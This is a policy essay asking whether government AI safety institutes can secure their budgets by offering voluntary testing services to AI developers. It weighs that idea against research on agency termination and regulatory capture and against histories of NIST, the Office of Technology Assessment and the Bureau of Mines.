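# Whether industry's need for technical services protects AI oversight bodies

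## The argument and the terms it needs

AI institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and help to develop standards for them, usually without any power to license products or fine companies. The UK and the US announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan established a third in February 2024. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes evaluation as central to the work of all three. Staff give a model a range of tasks to learn what it can do and how it behaves in areas such as hacking or chemical and biological weapons. Some of this is pre-deployment testing, in which people outside the developer examine a model before its release. Developers are the companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, that build the most capable models. The institutes also research how to measure risk, write voluntary guidelines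 for companies, and work with their counterparts abroad.

These oversight bodies depend on developers for voluntary access to models and on politicians for money. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a UK institute that cannot compel disclosure, demand changes to a model or block a release, and whose access developers can withdraw at any time. The American body had only $10 million and about a dozen staff in 2024.

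One proposal for preserving an institute after ministers and legislators lose interest is to make it useful to the industry it examines. The institute offers companies evaluation, standards and pre-deployment testing as voluntary services, which they may legally decline. The idea is that companies will find the services good and build them into how they prepare releases. If political attention fades a few years later, or a new government wants to cut the institute's funding, the companies' lobbyists will defend its budget to avoid losing those services, and the budget will survive.

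Officials and commentators have often made the first steps of this argument. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, told an interviewer in CSIS's *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* that her staff could bring companies expertise from across the federal government, on hacking from the defense and intelligence agencies and on biological risks from the departments of health, energy and homeland security. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argues for a permanent testing body by relying on a precedent at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency that houses the US institute. Since 2017 NIST has tested face-recognition software that developers submit voluntarily, and buyers can use the rankings to choose between products.

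The closest example of the final step, lobbying, is an October 2024 letter from ITI and ARI (2024), a technology trade association and an advocacy group. More than sixty organizations signed it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They asked congressional leaders to write the US institute into law and fund it before the end of that Congress. The letter is weak evidence for the proposal. The signatories wrote about American leadership and the danger of other countries setting the rules, but gave no sign that any of them would have struggled to ship a product without the institute's tests. Signing a letter also takes almost no effort. Congress did not pass the law in time, and according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), a House committee was still advancing a bill to do so in June 2026.

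### How often governments close agencies

Abolition is the formal end of a body, whether or not its work moves elsewhere. Loss of function is harder to see, because the body still exists but has lost the staff, authority or independence to do its work. Either can happen without the other. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator, in 1995, it created the Surface Transportation Board to carry on the remaining duties. Nobody has abolished the US center (the American AI institute, which the Commerce Department has renamed twice since 2023), but its staff now report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and that has raised doubts about its independence.

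Abolition is the easier of the two to count, and political scientists who have counted it have reached very different results. Herbert Kaufman began this work in 1976 with *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, which found that most of the federal organizations that existed in 1923 still existed in 1973. Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, used the *United States Government Manual* to track federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997, and found that more than half were gone by the end of that period. Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, did a similar study of bodies from Franklin Roosevelt's first term.

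| Study | Agencies | Ended | Endings per 100 agency-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman | 175 that existed in 1923, checked in 1973 | 27 (15%) | about 0.3 |
| Boin and colleagues | 63 created 1933–36, followed to 2007 | 47 (75%) | about 2.5 |
| Lewis | 426 created 1946–97, followed to 1997 | 251 (59%) | about 3.8 |

The last column divides the number of endings by the total years the agencies existed, so that studies of different lengths can be compared. The figure for Kaufman is approximate. Lewis reports 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

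The rates differ more than tenfold, and much of the difference probably comes from which agencies were sampled. An agency created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears in neither of Kaufman's snapshots, and such agencies were common: just over half of the Roosevelt bodies lasted twelve years or less. Kaufman also kept to the executive departments, many of whose bureaus did the core work of the state, and he admitted that his selection leaned heavily toward continuity. Lewis's definition, in contrast, raises his rate. He counted an agency as ended if it vanished with all its functions, but also if its name, location and functions changed while its staff carried on. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) compares twelve studies of this kind and notes that researchers interested in political control tend to count reorganizations as terminations,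 while those interested in the organizations themselves tend not to. Lewis's rate is the better guide for a new body, although some of the agencies he counted as ended went on working under another name.

In Lewis's data, the risk of closure rose largely because of politics. An agency's closure rate was about 67 percent higher under a president from a different party than the president who was in office when it was created. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to close as those the executive set up alone. The US institute was set up without a statute, and the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, warned in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute* that the Commerce Department could change the institute's scope or eliminate it by a simple internal decision. Carpenter and Lewis (2004) also found, in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, that the risk peaks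 about five years after an agency's creation, which fits their theory that politicians first need time to learn about the agency. If that pattern carries over, the risk for an institute that dates from late 2023 would peak around 2028. It may not carry over, because Lewis's data leave out research institutions and any office too small to appear in the *Manual*.

None of this tests the proposal directly. The review by Kuipers and colleagues covers thirteen factors, including age, legal basis and budget pressure, but not industry's reliance on the agency. The closest factor is whether the agency is a regulator. Regulators outlived other bodies in four of the five studies of this factor. This could hint that power over companies protects an agency better than service to them does, though regulators differ from other agencies in many other ways. Case histories are the best available evidence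 on dependence itself.

### Allies and capture

The idea that agencies survive because of their clients is older than AI. Herbert Simon and his colleagues wrote in 1950 that an agency looks to legislators, its clientele and other interested groups for the power it needs to survive. Anthony Downs and Theodore Lowi later added that these ties strengthen with age. Carpenter and Lewis reject the simple claim about age but still argue that a well-connected agency is hard to close, because politicians have to compensate its supporters.

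Samuel Huntington's 1952 article "The Marasmus of the ICC" describes what the friends may get in return. Farmers and shippers had wanted the Interstate Commerce Commission, which dated from 1887, as a check on the railroads. Huntington argued that as their support fell away, the commission came to depend on the railroads themselves. The railroads defended it against its rivals in government, and it favored them in its decisions on rates and on competition from trucks and barges. Industry protected the commission, which lasted another four decades after the article, so the case is uncomfortably close to the proposal working as designed. It is also a standard example of capture, in which an agency serves the industry it oversees at the public's expense.

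Marver Bernstein turned the story into a life cycle in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955). Public anger leads to the creation of a commission, which at first fights the industry. Then the public stops watching, and the commission begins to accommodate the companies it regulates and finally protects them. Bernstein expected capture to set in just when the proposal calls on industry for help.

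George Stigler went further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He argued that industries often want regulation because the state can do things for them that they cannot do for themselves, such as keeping out competitors. An AI institute can offer few such favors. *On the US AI Safety Institute*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, sets aside most of its writer's worries about political economy because the institute lacks regulatory powers. That seems a fair reply to Stigler, at least until a law or a big buyer makes the institute's standards compulsory. But it does not answer Huntington's point that the commission he studied became lenient because it needed allies, since a body without powers needs allies even more.

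Araujo and colleagues also worry that a comfortable voluntary arrangement may weaken the desire for real regulation. They suggest that institutes publish more about their work and leave regulation to other agencies, though they concede that this division separates the regulator from the people who understand the technology.

Daniel Carpenter's *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001) is more hopeful about what an agency can do for itself. Carpenter studied federal departments between 1862 and 1928 and asked why politicians deferred to some of them even when the politicians would have preferred a different policy. The Post Office and the Department of Agriculture won this deference, and the Interior Department mostly did not. The successful departments had built a reputation for doing something that nobody else could do. They also had ties to many groups with little in common, such as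 the farmers and anti-vice campaigners who supported the Post Office, so no single ally could get its way by threatening to leave. An institute that followed this pattern would try to make itself hard to replace for hospitals, insurers, banks and the armed forces as well as for developers. It would also have to protect its reputation, which testing can endanger. McBride (2024), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity*, objected to having NIST evaluate AI systems, arguing that its success had always depended on keeping politics away from measurement.

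### A small model of dependence

"Reliance" is a loose word, and a little arithmetic helps to pin it down. The model and its figures are purely illustrative. Let V be what a service is worth to a company in a year, and let S be what the best substitute would be worth to it, after the cost of buying or building that substitute. The company's dependence on the service is

D = V − S

or what it would lose if the service stopped and it turned to the next best thing. Suppose an institute's testing is worth $20 million a year to a developer, and that a mix of in-house testers and a private evaluator would be worth $15 million. Then D is $5 million. That is the most the company would sensibly spend each year on saving the institute, however warmly its executives praise the testing. A useful service with a good substitute creates little dependence.

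For AI institutes, then, much depends on S. Developers already test their own models, but they cannot easily reproduce the kind of government knowledge that Kelly offered or the credibility of an outside tester. Governments do not want to depend on companies' own safety claims, as CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* observes, so an outside result has some value that an internal one lacks.

Dependence also has to outweigh the cost of staying, and bad findings are part of that cost. Say a test turns up a flaw that delays a launch, and the delay costs the developer $100 million. That wipes out twenty years' worth of D. If the developer expects such a finding with probability p in any given year, it has reason to keep using the service only while

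p × $100 million < $5 million

which means while it puts the chance below 5 percent. After one such delay it will probably put the chance higher than that, and leave. Even if there were no substitute at all, so that D was the full $20 million, the threshold would rise only to 20 percent.

If the flaw would have cost the developer more than the $100 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the developer gained from the test and should come back for another. The finding drives it away when the flaw would have harmed mainly other people, and such flaws are a large part of the reason for having a public tester. A developer can also release the model anyway, and the finding then costs it little unless somebody publishes it. Staff at an institute can work this out too, and they may start to pick gentler tests or keep awkward results private, which people outside would have a hard time noticing.

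A legal gate is an approval that a company must have by law before it may sell or operate a product, as with a new drug. Such a gate removes the limit. If a product stands to earn $1 billion and the delay costs $100 million, the company puts up with the delay rather than lose the $1 billion. It can still press for a quicker or laxer gate, or for delegation, in which the agency hands some of its checking to private parties, including employees of the company under review. While the law stands, companies want the agency to have enough reviewers to get their products through on time, but some might prefer that Congress repeal the law and close the agency.

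Even a large total dependence may not lead to lobbying. If twenty companies each have a D of $5 million, closure would cost them $100 million a year in total. If an effective defense of the budget costs $10 million a year, the group would benefit from paying for it. But no single company gains enough to pay for it alone, and each would keep the service whether or not it had contributed, so each has a reason to leave the lobbying to the others. Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), along with its main exception, which is that a member with a big enough stake may pay for everybody. In this example, a single developer with a D of $30 million would have a big enough stake. Trade associations also help by spreading the cost, which is roughly how ITI and ARI gathered their signatures.

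The most reliable lobbyists for the institute would be a few big developers with a great deal at stake, and those are the companies whose models it tests. Carpenter's broad mix of allies would leave the institute more independent, but the broader the mix, the easier it is for each ally to assume that another will do the lobbying.

Two separate questions therefore apply to any agency that has relied on serving industry. The first is whether the agency survived, and whether industry's dependence on it contributed to its survival. The second is whether its staff could still refuse an approval or report a finding that a company badly did not want, and have that refusal or finding stand.

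## NIST: measurement standards and shared reference data

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) looks like the proposal's best case. It licenses nobody, and companies with no legal duty to deal with it rely on its work every day. Industry helped to create it. At the end of the nineteenth century, American makers of electrical equipment had no national laboratory to set the exact size of the volt or the ampere. According to NIST, the lack of standards often led to lawsuits, and manufacturers had to send instruments abroad to be calibrated against more accurate ones. Treasury Secretary Lyman Gage proposed a national laboratory in 1900, leading scientists and industrialists campaigned for it, and Congress founded the National Bureau of Standards in 1901. The Bureau took its present name in 1988.

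NIST's *Measures for Progress*, the Bureau's official history, concedes in its foreword that companies can set some standards without a government body. Screw makers, for example, can agree among themselves on a common range of sizes and threads. But it argues that in many other areas only a federal agency has the authority to secure agreement. That seems right for the electrical companies, which needed a reference that a rival, a customer and a judge would all accept. They could use foreign laboratories instead, but doing so was slow and inconvenient, and it left American industry relying on other governments.

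### From the factory to the national standard

Suppose a factory makes steel shafts that must be 25 millimeters thick. An inspector measures them with a micrometer, and checks the micrometer by closing it on a gauge block, a small piece of steel whose length is known very precisely. Every year or so, the factory sends its blocks to a commercial calibration laboratory, which compares them with a better set. That laboratory sends its own best blocks to NIST, where staff measure them against the wavelength of laser light. The wavelength links the block's length to the meter, which international agreement defines as the distance light travels in a vacuum in 1/299,792,458 of a second.

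A measurement is traceable if a documented, unbroken chain of calibrations connects it to a reference like this one, with a stated uncertainty at every step. When the errors at each step are independent, the uncertainties combine as

u = √(u₁² + u₂² + u₃²)

If NIST's measurement is uncertain by 0.03 micrometers (thousandths of a millimeter), the commercial laboratory's comparison by 0.1 and the factory's micrometer by 1, the total uncertainty is about 1.005 micrometers, nearly all of it from the factory's own tool. The factory relies on NIST to make its measurements agree with other people's. A customer three states away, whose chain of calibrations also ends at NIST, will measure the same shaft and get the same answer, and the shaft will fit the customer's bearing.

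Shop scales and fuel pumps rely on a similar chain, but theirs is backed by law. NIST supplies calibrations and standards to the states, and the states enforce the law on weights and measures, so NIST does not have to punish anyone itself.

NIST sells standard reference materials, which are samples whose composition its chemists have measured and certified. A refinery's laboratory that needs to measure the sulfur in a tank of diesel can buy a bottle of certified fuel and run it through its own analyzer. If the reading differs from the certificate, the laboratory adjusts the analyzer. Buyers who check their instruments against the same material have less reason to argue with the refinery over a cargo.

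The research institute RTI estimated the value of these sulfur samples in *Economic Impact of Standard Reference Materials for Sulfur in Fossil Fuels* (2000), a study for NIST. Its economists interviewed companies that made, sold and burned fuel, and estimated what less certain measurements would have cost them, for example through disputes and removing more sulfur than the rules required. They estimated the benefits at 113 times the program's cost, with a net value of more than $400 million.

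A study like this takes nearly the right approach, because it compares a service with what companies would have had without it. But part of the estimate rests on managers' guesses about conditions they had never worked under, and an agency that commissions such studies has reason to pick its successes. The $400 million total is also a poor guide to lobbying, because it was spread over many years and over mines, refineries, power stations and their customers. It is hard to imagine any one of them lobbying Washington for diesel reference samples.

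A second reason to be careful with NIST as a precedent is that its calibrations seldom threaten anyone. A factory that learns its gauge block is slightly short is glad to know and corrects for the error. An AI institute's test results are more like a verdict on a product, and when the Bureau gave such a verdict in the early 1950s, its director lost his job.

### The battery additive

When a lead-acid car battery discharges, lead sulfate forms on its plates. Charging normally converts it back, but if the battery is charged badly, the sulfate can build up as hard crystals until the battery can no longer start an engine. From the 1920s, small firms sold powders that supposedly fixed this. The Bureau tested such powders, condemned them in 1925, and from 1931 sent a four-page notice to anyone who asked. The historian Joseph Martin (2025) describes one seller's dispute with the Bureau in *Physics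 Today*.

Jess Ritchie, a California entrepreneur, began selling Battery AD-X2 in the late 1940s. Chemical analysis showed a familiar mixture of magnesium sulfate and sodium sulfate, but Ritchie insisted that his product was different and asked the Bureau to exempt it from its general condemnation of battery additives. He had the support of Merle Randall, a respected retired Berkeley chemist who had coauthored a standard textbook, and many letters from satisfied customers. The Bureau's staff tested AD-X2 repeatedly, once in collaboration with Ritchie, and found no effect. They thought the letters could be explained by the product's instructions, which told customers to clean the battery posts, top up and stir the fluid, and charge slowly. All of these steps might revive a weak battery without the powder.

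By early 1952, according to APS News' *This Month in Physics History* (2024), 29 members of Congress had contacted the Bureau about the additive, and several federal agencies and a congressional committee had asked for new tests. Allen Astin, a physicist who had become acting director six months earlier, agreed to one more test. He supervised it himself that May, using a procedure that Ritchie had said was sure to show the product's merits, and the Bureau reached the same verdict as before. In February 1953 the Post Office, relying on the Bureau's tests, issued a fraud order that stopped Ritchie's company from doing business by mail.

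Ritchie found a sympathetic listener in Sinclair Weeks, Secretary of Commerce in the new Eisenhower administration. Weeks had chaired the board of a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the Postmaster General to suspend the fraud order, and in late March, before Weeks and Astin had met, one of Weeks's assistant secretaries asked Astin to resign. Weeks complained that the Bureau had "not been sufficiently objective" and had ignored "the play of the market place."

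When the news broke on March 31, a former president of the American Physical Society telephoned Enrico Fermi, then its president, to ask whether the society should respond. Other scientific organizations joined in, and individual scientists wrote to Weeks and Eisenhower. According to History Today's *AD-X2*, the Bureau's staff arrived on April 3 to find two dozen carnations at the gate, in memory of Astin and the Bureau's traditions. Scores of technical staff threatened to resign. On April 17 Weeks announced that Astin could stay while the National Academy of Sciences reviewed the Bureau and its testing of the additive.

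A Senate committee held hearings in June. Edward Thye, the Republican chairman, could not believe that so many practical businessmen had wasted their money on the additive. He asked why laboratory results should outweigh the experience of mechanics who used it. Astin answered that a laboratory test was more practical because it allowed much better control over everything else that affects a battery. Some senators remained unconvinced, and the committee concluded in its final report that the additive's effectiveness was an open question.

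The Academy's reports came out in October. Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953) quotes the reviewers as calling the tests "excellent" and the evidence adequate to support the Bureau's position that AD-X2 was "without merit." Weeks kept Astin, who ran the Bureau until 1969. At about the same time, the Post Office dropped the fraud order, which left Ritchie free to go on selling. It said that it could not prove he had meant to deceive anyone and cited the senators' view that the question was still open.

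Scientists won Astin's job back, and Martin credits censures by dozens of scientific organizations with forcing Weeks to retreat. Companies that used the Bureau's calibrations have no visible role in that account, and the businesses that do appear are mostly Ritchie's satisfied customers. Some manufacturers may have written letters that the account doesn't mention, but if fear of losing the Bureau's services had driven the campaign, its industrial clients should have led it. The scientists instead wanted to keep politicians from overruling technical judgments, and some did not much like Astin. Members of the committee that Congress had set up to oversee the Bureau at first thought of using the dispute to install a director they preferred.

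The case is also narrower than the proposal needs. Weeks wanted a friendlier director, and the Bureau's existence was never in much doubt. The scientists protected its ability to report an unwelcome result, and even that remained limited. The cover of the National Bureau of Standards' *Report on Battery Additives* (1953), dated the day before Weeks backed down, reserved its public release to the Commerce Department. Astin never withdrew the finding, and the reviewers upheld it, but it did not keep the product off the market.

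### A shared list of software flaws

One of NIST's reference data services offers a more recent test. Researchers and software companies now report tens of thousands of security flaws a year. Since 1999, the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program has given each publicly known flaw a number so that everyone can identify it the same way. CVE-2017-0144, for example, is the Windows flaw behind the 2017 WannaCry attack. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) pays for the program, and MITRE, a nonprofit research organization, runs it under contract. More than 530 software companies, research groups and national agencies can assign the numbers, according to Government Executive's *A crucial cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (2026).

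NIST's National Vulnerability Database copies each new CVE record within about an hour. Analysts then add details that help users judge their risk: a severity score, the type of weakness, useful links and a list of affected products that other software can read. A company's security scanner can match that list against the programs on the company's machines and flag the ones that need fixing. The database is free, and private companies don't have to use it, but many have built it into their routines. It had about 300,000 users in the month before April 7, 2026.

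In February 2024 the analysts' work almost stopped. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) attributes this to contracting and funding problems. NIST relied on a single contractor under an arrangement open only to small businesses, and a larger company bought that contractor in 2021. Managers knew by July 2022 that they would need a new contractor but did not have one under contract until May 2024. CISA, which had provided about half of the database's funding in fiscal year 2023 (nearly $3.8 million), did not renew its support. The NIST division chief in charge was unwilling to ask for more money, citing other priorities. NIST's leaders transferred extra funds only after the work had been at a near standstill for more than a month.

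A service with users across the economy broke down because it lacked a few million dollars and a timely contract. In April 2024, more than fifty security professionals wrote to Congress and the Commerce Secretary asking for an investigation. The organizer told the inspector general that neither NIST nor the Commerce Department replied. NIST promised to clear the backlog by the end of September, which required processing about 6,200 flaws a month, but its analysts never processed more than 5,000. The backlog grew from about 13,000 at the start of June 2024 to more than 27,000 at the end of 2025.

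Poor management does not explain all of this. NIST (2026) announced in April that submissions had risen 263 percent between 2020 and 2025. Its analysts handled nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, and still fell further behind. NIST therefore stopped trying to analyze every flaw and now concentrates on those that could do the most widespread damage. It has moved the older backlog into a category called "Not Scheduled." Anyone who needs the details of a lower-priority flaw can ask by email.

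Some users responded by relying on the database less. When the inspector general's staff surveyed the people who had signed the open letter, 75 percent of those who answered said they had cut back, although 80 percent still thought the database offered data they could not get elsewhere. The signers were critics of the database, so the 75 percent figure probably overstates how much users as a whole cut back. But it points to a weakness in the proposal, because a decline in quality gives companies a reason to find substitutes, and each company that finds one has less reason to fight for the original.

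The government built one substitute itself when CISA began its own analysis program in May 2024. By the end of 2025, CISA and NIST had duplicated at least 21,000 pieces of work, using the same contractor. CISA stopped listing affected products in December 2024, partly because the task took so long. NIST was then the only federal source of this information, which automated scanners need.

The CVE list had its own, much faster crisis. On April 15, 2025, MITRE warned that federal funding for the list would run out the next day. The news alarmed security professionals, and CISA extended the contract late that night, according to Nextgov/FCW's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). On April 16, MITRE thanked industry, government and the wider security community for "overwhelming support."

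The proposal appears to have worked here. A useful service was in danger, its users protested, and the money arrived within about a day. It is harder to tell how much the protests mattered. The Record's *CISA extends CVE program contract with MITRE* reported that the $57.8 million contract already contained an option to continue until March 2026, so CISA did not need to find a new arrangement overnight. Matt Hartman, a senior CISA official, denied that money was the problem and called it "a contract administration issue." Another official later blamed a broad review of contracts. The protests may have sped up an extension that was coming anyway, or they may have prevented the review from letting the program lapse.

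Even on the generous reading, users were defending the CVE list, and many cared less about who ran it. Members of CVE's own board launched the CVE Foundation, which promised to make the program stable and independent. An opinion post, Energy Central's *The good news is CISA will probably keep paying*, guessed that the foundation had enough pledges from organizations and governments to give MITRE a considerably larger contract than before. If so, users were willing to pay for the service, but through a body other than the agency that had nearly let it lapse. The European Union's cybersecurity agency has also taken a larger part in the program and wants a place at the top level alongside CISA and MITRE. It runs its own vulnerability database, though that database still relies on CVE numbers.

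CISA has kept control of the CVE program so far. In January 2026 the program's board learned that funding would not abruptly end in March and that plans ran well past that date. In September CISA published a plan to improve the quality of the data, which outside experts met with skepticism (Starks 2026, *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program*). A new framework for the program followed in November. But CVE still has no law of its own. Two House Democrats proposed one as an amendment to the annual defense bill, and in July the House Rules Committee left it off the list of amendments that would get a vote. CISA's vulnerability chief liked the idea of legal recognition but worried about rules that would make the program less flexible.

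Users' dependence probably helped CVE get through its funding emergency, and the longer funding that followed has some value. Dependence did much less for NIST's database, although many of the same people use both. The most likely reason is that CVE had a deadline, since MITRE could name the day the money would stop and everyone could see what would happen then. NIST's database got worse over many months, while users found partial replacements and officials announced targets.

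### What Congress protected

For fiscal year 2026, the White House asked to cut NIST's overall budget by $325 million from the 2025 level, objecting that NIST awards had paid for curricula promoting "a radical climate agenda." MeriTalk reported that a House panel rejected the cut and proposed an increase of nearly $123 million. The final law, in January 2026, gave NIST's laboratories slightly less than the year before. The White House again asked for deep cuts for 2027, but wanted more money for the AI center that NIST houses.

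R&D World saw the House's response to the 2027 request as another case of the president asking for deep cuts and Congress rejecting them. That is true of the total, but the breakdown in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a presentation by two NIST officials, is less reassuring for the laboratories. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| | 2025 enacted | 2026 enacted | 2027 White House request | 2027 House bill |
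|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory programs | 857 | 844 | 729 | 725 |
| Advice centers for manufacturers | 175 | 175 | 0 | 175 |
| Projects chosen by members of Congress | 0 | 663 | 0 | 275 |
| Other, mainly buildings | 125 | 165 | 125 | 125 |
| Total | 1,157 | 1,847 | 854 | 1,300 |

The House bill would cut NIST's laboratory programs, which maintain the measurement standards and reference materials, by 14 percent from their 2026 level, slightly more than the White House requested. The House saved the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a network of centers that advise smaller manufacturers in every state, and local projects that individual members had requested. The same projects account for nearly all of the apparent jump in NIST's budget in 2026.

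The 2027 figures are not final. Smith (2026), in *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*, reported that Congress had passed a stopgap bill to fund the government through December 11, and the Senate committee has since published its own bill. If the House's figures become law, they will be hard to explain by industry's reliance on each program, because a firm that lost its advice center could hire a consultant, but few manufacturers could replace the national measurement system.

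A better explanation is that the centers' clients know who helps them and which member of Congress to call. In April 2025, when NIST declined to renew funding for the centers in ten states, members of Congress objected and the agency restored the money for the rest of the fiscal year. The factory with the micrometer may never have dealt with NIST. It uses a commercial calibration laboratory, and if the standards behind that laboratory's certificates slowly got worse, the factory's staff might not notice for years.

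## Two US technical agencies that Congress closed in the mid-1990s

NIST has survived every attempt to cut it, but studying only survivors would make industry's support look more protective than it is. Congress closed two other technical bodies in the mid-1990s. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which explained science and technology to legislators, shut in September 1995, and the Bureau of Mines, which did research for the mining industry, shut in early 1996. The Bureau served an industry and OTA did not, so comparing them offers a very rough test of whether serving an industry protects an agency. The test is limited because the same Republican majority closed both, having just won Congress for the first time in four decades on a promise to cut spending. The two cases show that useful agencies can be closed, but not how often this happens or whether a Congress less intent on cutting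 spending would have spared them.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972, when members of both parties were tired of relying on the president's agencies for technical facts. A board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, approved its studies, and most requests came from committee chairs. By the 1990s OTA had a budget of about $22 million and a legal limit of 143 staff, and it brought in perhaps 2,000 outside experts a year. It produced about 750 assessments, background papers and other publications in all, according to *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020), a Congressional Research Service history.

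*Science and Congress* (Keiper, 2005) describes how OTA's staff worked. A major study usually took 18 to 24 months and cost around half a million dollars. The staff reviewed the evidence, consulted people who disagreed about it, and gave Congress a set of options without recommending one. In 1983, a committee asked OTA about lie detectors. OTA found no scientific support for using them to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress strictly limited employers' use of them. A 1994 study of new computers for the Social Security Administration helped Congress save several hundred million dollars, many times OTA's annual budget.

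OTA also published unwelcome findings. In 1984 it published a paper by an outside physicist, who concluded that President Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles had only a remote chance of working as advertised. The Pentagon and the White House objected strenuously, but OTA published two larger studies, in 1985 and 1988, that gave the shield's supporters little more hope. OTA stayed open for eleven years after the first paper.

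But OTA largely depended on its clients to request studies. In the Senate debate on closing it, the Republican Connie Mack complained that OTA had never studied the Superconducting Super Collider, a hugely expensive particle accelerator (Congressional Record, 1995). Ernest Hollings, a Democrat, replied that the committee chairmen already favored the project and did not want a study. If Hollings was right, the clients avoided an unwelcome finding by not requesting a study. A developer can likewise avoid one by declining an AI institute's tests when they are voluntary.

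### Why Congress closed it

In June 1995 the House took up a spending bill that gave OTA nothing. Amo Houghton, the New York Republican who chaired OTA's board, proposed moving it into the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which answers legislators' research questions, with a reduced budget of $15 million. According to AIP's *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995), the House rejected his proposal by one vote, 214 to 213, and Democrats protested that Republican leaders had ignored two members who were still trying to vote. The leaders agreed to cancel the result, and the House approved the proposal the next day, 220 to 204.

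In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar rescue. A committee of both chambers then dropped OTA from the final bill. According to COSSA's *House, Senate Agree to Kill Technology Office* (1995), the committee agreed with Democratic senator Harry Reid that OTA was "a luxury."

Republican distrust clearly played a part. Many Republicans resented the missile studies, and some remembered the 1970s, when Democratic senator Edward Kennedy seemed to be running OTA for his own purposes. Peter Blair, a former assistant director of OTA, told an interviewer in Statecraft's *How to Assess the Future's Technologies* that the missile studies were not the main reason for the closure. Blair has an obvious interest in denying that OTA was biased, but the Senate vote partly supports him. The roll call in the Congressional Record (1995) shows that ten Democrats voted to end OTA and ten Republicans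 voted to save it. If those ten Democrats had sided with most of their party, the rescue plan would have survived. One of the plan's Republican sponsors, Orrin Hatch, had fought bitterly with an earlier OTA director over a proposed study of population growth and contraception.

Critics were right that OTA was slow, but that alone doesn't explain much about why Congress closed it. Several members suggested replacing it with the National Academies, which are private scientific bodies, but a typical Academies study also took about 18 months, after six to nine months of contracting. Congress still asked the Academies for 59 studies in 1997–98, up from the usual 22 or so per two-year Congress.

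OTA's small size probably hurt it more. It cost about 1 percent of Congress's own budget, so closing it saved little but let the new majority claim to have eliminated an entire agency. The Senate bill cut far more, $68 million, from the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, whose staff was set to fall by a quarter from the 1993 level. GAO survived because it was large enough to keep operating after the cuts. An AI institute with a few dozen staff would be as easy to close as OTA was.

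Blair puts more weight on the lack of support among ordinary members of Congress. OTA's real clients were the committee chairs, who lost those posts after the 1994 election. Many new members hardly knew what OTA was. Several people who had served on its board defended it, but few others did.

An industry client might have saved the Office of Technology Assessment. Five senators changing sides would have reversed the Senate vote, and a few determined companies might have persuaded that many. But with such a small margin, faster reports or less resentment over missile defense might also have been enough.

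Ron Packard, the House Republican in charge of the bill, acknowledged "the invaluable service of OTA" but argued that GAO, CRS and others could do the same work. In the earlier model's terms, he rated the value of the service (V) high and the substitute (S) almost as high, which left little dependence (D). Congress acted on that estimate without testing it, and dependence protects an agency only if the people who control its budget notice it in time.

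OTA's founding law did not protect it either. Congress left the 1972 act in place but stopped funding the agency. Lewis found that statutory agencies close less often on average, but the companies that asked Congress in 2024 to write the US institute into law were wise to ask for funding as well.

### The Bureau of Mines

Congress created the Bureau of Mines in 1910. By the 1990s it had about 1,800 employees and a $150 million budget. Its staff developed ways to extract, process and recycle minerals, studied how to keep miners safe, and published figures on production, prices, stocks and trade. The Bureau had little power to refuse anything. It had once enforced mine safety rules, but in 1973 the Interior Department gave that job to a separate agency to avoid a conflict with the Bureau's work developing mineral resources.

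In *She was forced to close the Bureau of Mines. Could it return?*, Northey (2024) interviews Rhea Graham, the bureau's last director, and places the closure amid "congressional budget wars." More than 1,000 people lost their jobs with 90 days' notice.

Having an industry to serve did not keep the Bureau open. It is unclear how hard the mining companies fought for it, so the case is limited evidence about lobbying. They may have fought hard and lost, or done little to defend the Bureau despite its more than eighty years of service. They may also have lobbied for the work they valued most without minding which agency did it.

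Murphy (1997), in *Update on the continuing functions of the former US Bureau of Mines*, traced where the work went.

| Work of the Bureau | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Minerals statistics and much of the related analysis | Moved to the US Geological Survey |
| Mine health and safety research in Pittsburgh and Spokane | Moved to the Energy Department, then in fiscal year 1997 to NIOSH, the federal institute for workplace safety research |
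| Environmental research in Pittsburgh; materials research in Albany, Oregon | Moved to the Energy Department |
| Surveys of mineral land in Alaska; the helium program | Moved to the Bureau of Land Management |
| Mine maps | Moved to the Office of Surface Mining |
| Research centers in Denver, Minneapolis, Reno, Rolla, Salt Lake City and Tuscaloosa | Closed |
| Field centers in Denver and Spokane; regulatory and policy analysis; headquarters | Closed |

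Most employees lost their jobs. About 600 moved with their work and about 1,200 were let go, though the U.S. Department of the Interior put the second figure nearer 1,000.

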